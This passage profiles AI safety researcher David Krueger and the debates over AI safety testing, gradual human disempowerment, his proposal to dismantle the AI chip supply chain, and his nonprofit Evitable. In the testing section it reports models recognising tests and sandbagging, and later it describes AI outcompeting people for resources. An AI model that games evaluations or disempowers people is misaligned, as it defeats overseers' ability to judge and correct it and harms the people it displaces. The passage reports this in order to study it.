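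Krueger had doubts about technical work before he joined the Taskforce. In his Future of Life Institute profile, from his time at Cambridge, he played down technical research and wanted AI experts to take a substantial part in governance. He told Mattila that he had hoped for a bigger reaction from governments after the Statement on AI Risk. He seems to have joined the Taskforce to help bring about that reaction, and found that it mostly ran experiments.

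### Does testing give false assurance?

Krueger told the Canadian committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Gal and AISI had both accepted much the same limit. The disagreement is about what people do with a good result. If ministers or companies relax when a model passes, they could be worse off than if they had admitted that they didn't know whether it was safe.

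In his essay *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026), Krueger called testing "largely a matter of vibes". He argued that no existing set of tests can show that a model won't "go rogue", and that a developer can design a model to fool any particular test.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, its behaviour does not show what it will do after release. Krueger cited a recent release by Anthropic, saying the company had been unable to evaluate its models properly and was "pretty sure" they knew about the testing. He was paraphrasing and did not name the models, so his remark is weak evidence about what Anthropic did. The general problem is less controversial. One reader of his essay, who wanted mandatory safety standards instead of a halt, also accepted that there was evidence of models recognising tests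 and "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming.

This matters less when a test finds something bad, because the result gives no false assurance and a model cannot fake a break-in that it lacks the skill to carry out. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. A real company might have been harder to attack, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

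The same experiment also shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed to break into the network. That result may have been accurate, but it would have been a poor guide to what the next models could do.

Irving offered a different defence of the institute in *Reflections on AISI*, where he wrote that he had seen many cases of technical research informing important policy choices. In his first few days, officials asked him to help get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. More recently, AISI's findings about Anthropic's Mythos model had received wide attention in the UK and other governments. He also wrote that much of the institute's influence was behind the scenes, where outsiders cannot check it. Irving was not neutral, since he loved the job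 and was encouraging readers to apply for it. His examples are still good evidence that officials used the research, though they do not show that the risk fell as a result.

Irving is also an awkward opponent for Krueger because he evidently shares much of Krueger's alarm and still thinks that AISI's work is valuable. He wrote that his planned alignment research would mix approaches because no single one was very likely to work. In a later interview with Tom Reed, he argued that governments should slow the race towards superintelligence now.

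Krueger is right that passing today's tests is poor evidence that a very capable model is safe. The phrase "false assurances" is less fair to AISI, which has warned about the limits of its tests and published alarming results. It would better fit a company that treats a passed test as permission to release its model. But AISI's warnings only help if somebody acts on them, and ministers did not give it the power to block a release when they set it up.

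### From unsolved problems to a loss of human influence

Krueger thinks alignment and interpretability are in the same state as testing. Researchers, including him, have worked on all three for more than a decade, but he told Mattila that they have no plan they could carry out in a known amount of time, even with an infinite budget. The problems might take decades to solve or be unsolvable for the kind of AI that companies now build. Meanwhile, he expects AI to surpass people at almost everything within four or five years.

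Krueger told the Canadian committee that developers can instil goals in a system only approximately. A small error might be enough for a superintelligent system to take resources that people need to survive. This argument depends on how well the system tolerates correction and how small the error is, and Krueger cannot know either in advance. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he wrote that he believes alignment "is not doomed". But he argues that nobody should build superintelligence on the assumption that a solution will arrive in time.

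He also thinks many of his colleagues pay too much attention to the technical side. If one company lets AI make its business decisions while a competitor insists on human approval, and the AI makes better decisions faster, the cautious company loses money and may fail. Its managers may therefore hand over decisions to a system they do not trust. Workers face similar pressure if refusing to use AI makes them unemployable, and so do governments if they fear a rival. Whoever hands over the most decisions gains the most on paper, but the AI then decides how to use those gains.

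*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger wrote with five co-authors, sets out the consequences in detail. It begins by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The rest, which is easier to overlook, is that institutions need people to do the work. People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and customers can pay for it because they have jobs too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour.

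If AI does most of the work, these connections weaken. People lose their wages and with them much of their influence as customers, and a strike no longer hurts an employer who can manage without the strikers. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits influencing politics and culture, which makes it harder to pass laws that would slow the replacement. Even brutal governments of the past needed people to run them, which set some limit on how badly they could treat everyone.

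Kulveit and colleagues described a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps thanks to a basic income, but have little say in what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. Either could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. The UK government had described a similar process in its 2023 discussion paper, but Kulveit and colleagues went further, arguing that it could lead to human extinction. They also admitted that nobody had a plausible plan for preventing it.

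### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objected in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people who lose their wages may still own shares, land and AI companies. If AI systems do what their owners want, they can invest this wealth well, and the profits will go to the owners. Governments can also tax any income AI systems earn. Davidson agreed that most people might lose their influence, but he thought a small group of owners and officials would probably keep theirs.

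He argued that the AI would usually have to be misaligned for that group to lose control as well. Otherwise, truthful AI advisers would warn the leaders of a few countries and companies, who would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. He guessed that everyone losing power despite successful alignment was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He described his notes as very rough, and when he tried to construct the best version of the scenario, he found it more convincing than he had expected.

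The objection does not make the future sound much better for anyone outside the small group. Krueger accepts that a few people might hold all the power for a while, but he told Mattila this would probably be "transient", because competition would push them to hand over decisions too. Legal ownership may not protect them for ever. The British state still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say over how it spends them. The comparison is imperfect, since British kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, which is closer to a sudden takeover than a gradual one.

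*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for part of Krueger's case. An AI system's gains from trading with people shrink to zero as it stops depending on them. However, people end up worse off than before only if the AI also wants resources they have. An AI system that cares about human welfare would have a reason to leave people enough to live on, so alignment still matters.

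In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticised the theory on sociological grounds, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues included feedback that worsens the problem but left out feedback that would slow it down. People who see themselves losing power may protest, organise or refuse to use AI, and the resulting conflict could change the course of events entirely. Kulveit and colleagues did discuss resistance, but they expected companies and governments to overcome it. When Mattila made a similar objection about people who reject technology, Krueger replied that those who refuse AI will lose power to those who adopt it. That is plausible for a single company or country, but less convincing if enough people resist at the same time, which is what Krueger is now trying to bring about.

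### The case for removing the chips

In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026), Krueger wrote that human disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". By the time of his interviews with Mattila, he had gone further and thought that the end of humanity was more likely than not on the current trajectory. He did not calculate this probability, and he also said there was "a good chance that things turn out okay or even great". His policy does not depend on this estimate. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* (2026), he argued that getting rid of advanced AI chips would clearly be worth it to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction within ten years.

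Krueger wants an indefinite international moratorium, backed by the removal of the hardware that makes more powerful AI possible. He described how to remove it in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* in April 2026. The supply chain has several bottlenecks. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which uses lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Most of the finished chips are in data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Governments would close the relevant factories, compensate their owners and pay people to hand in any remaining chips. The United States and China would have to agree first and check each other's compliance.

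Mattila objected that this would give governments extraordinary power over private companies and information, and he worried that well-connected companies would benefit and innovation would suffer. Krueger answered that the alternatives require more intrusion. If governments allowed powerful AI but insisted that people make the important decisions, they would have to watch what everyone did on their computers. If they removed the chips, he argued, they could leave ordinary computer users alone, though they might need to keep specialists from the chip industry under surveillance. This is a good reply to the fear of mass surveillance, but it does less to answer the complaint about economic power, since governments would still be shutting down a large industry.

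The second objection is that a halt would sacrifice the benefits of AI. Mattila pointed out that earlier technologies had brought great prosperity despite the jobs they destroyed, and suggested that democracies could share the gains. Krueger replied that this was possible but that it would be reckless to count on it. He thinks consumers would give up little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. But giving up AI could delay scientific discoveries and new medicines, which would harm patients who needed them. It is also unclear how much of the chip industry could stay open. One reader asked whether Krueger meant to close TSMC entirely, given that people would still want phones.

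Krueger's reply to the third difficulty, enforcement, is more original. He argues that a halt would be easier to police than a treaty that allowed some AI development. Under such a treaty, countries would have to agree on which uses of the chips were safe, and each would have an incentive to choose tests that favoured its own models. They would also have to check how every large group of chips was being used. A country that broke the treaty could misuse its existing chips within days. If the chips and factories were gone, rebuilding them would take years, and other countries would have time to negotiate.

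The comparison works, but Krueger deliberately left out the difficulty of getting countries to sign a treaty. A reader of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* pointed out that this omission biases the argument. A looser treaty might be harder to enforce and still be the better choice, because more countries would accept it or it would preserve more of AI's benefits. Krueger conceded that he had not worked out to his satisfaction which political obstacles he could fairly ignore. He also admitted that dismantling the supply chain becomes less effective over time, because factories spread, chips accumulate and people can download increasingly capable open-weight models.

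Others still see a role for regulation. David Manheim, who largely agrees with Krueger, argued in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* (2026) that national laws can deal with fraud or discrimination while treaties deal with the race between countries. Krueger replied that he had not meant to set the two against each other, and that a halt would free countries to regulate as they liked without fear of falling behind. A commenter on Manheim's essay preferred to make developers produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators could start with the largest companies in one place, such as California, without waiting for China, and demand stronger evidence as models grew more capable. This approach would depend on someone being able to judge whether the evidence was good enough, so Krueger's original complaint about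 testing would apply to it too.

### Montreal and Evitable

Krueger moved to the University of Montreal as an assistant professor in November 2024 and was free to speak publicly again. He is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. His Mila biography, *David Scott Krueger*, lists education, outreach and advocacy alongside technical research as ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

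In November 2025 Krueger announced Evitable, a nonprofit whose name means "not inevitable". Its mission, according to *My new nonprofit Evitable is hiring* (2025), is to "inform and organize the public" about the risks of AI and end the race to superintelligence. In *Evitable*, a fundraising page on Manifund, Krueger's team said it had funded itself so far and had tentative promises of $40,000 from private donors. Krueger hopes that in ten years people will look back on the race much the way they now look back on slavery.

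In his launch essay, *AI is not inevitable* (2025), Krueger wrote that the barriers to a halt are "political, not technical". He expects opinion to change quickly once people take the danger seriously, partly because many already dislike the idea of AI taking their jobs or making humans irrelevant. Several readers of his essay on political feasibility were doubtful, citing the profits and military advantages expected from AI. One said that governments often ignore public disapproval when the incentives are large enough.

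In September 2026, some of the people with those incentives began calling for AI companies to slow development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him. Krueger told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that the calls were "very, very welcome" but that the plans did not go far enough or fast enough. He wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".
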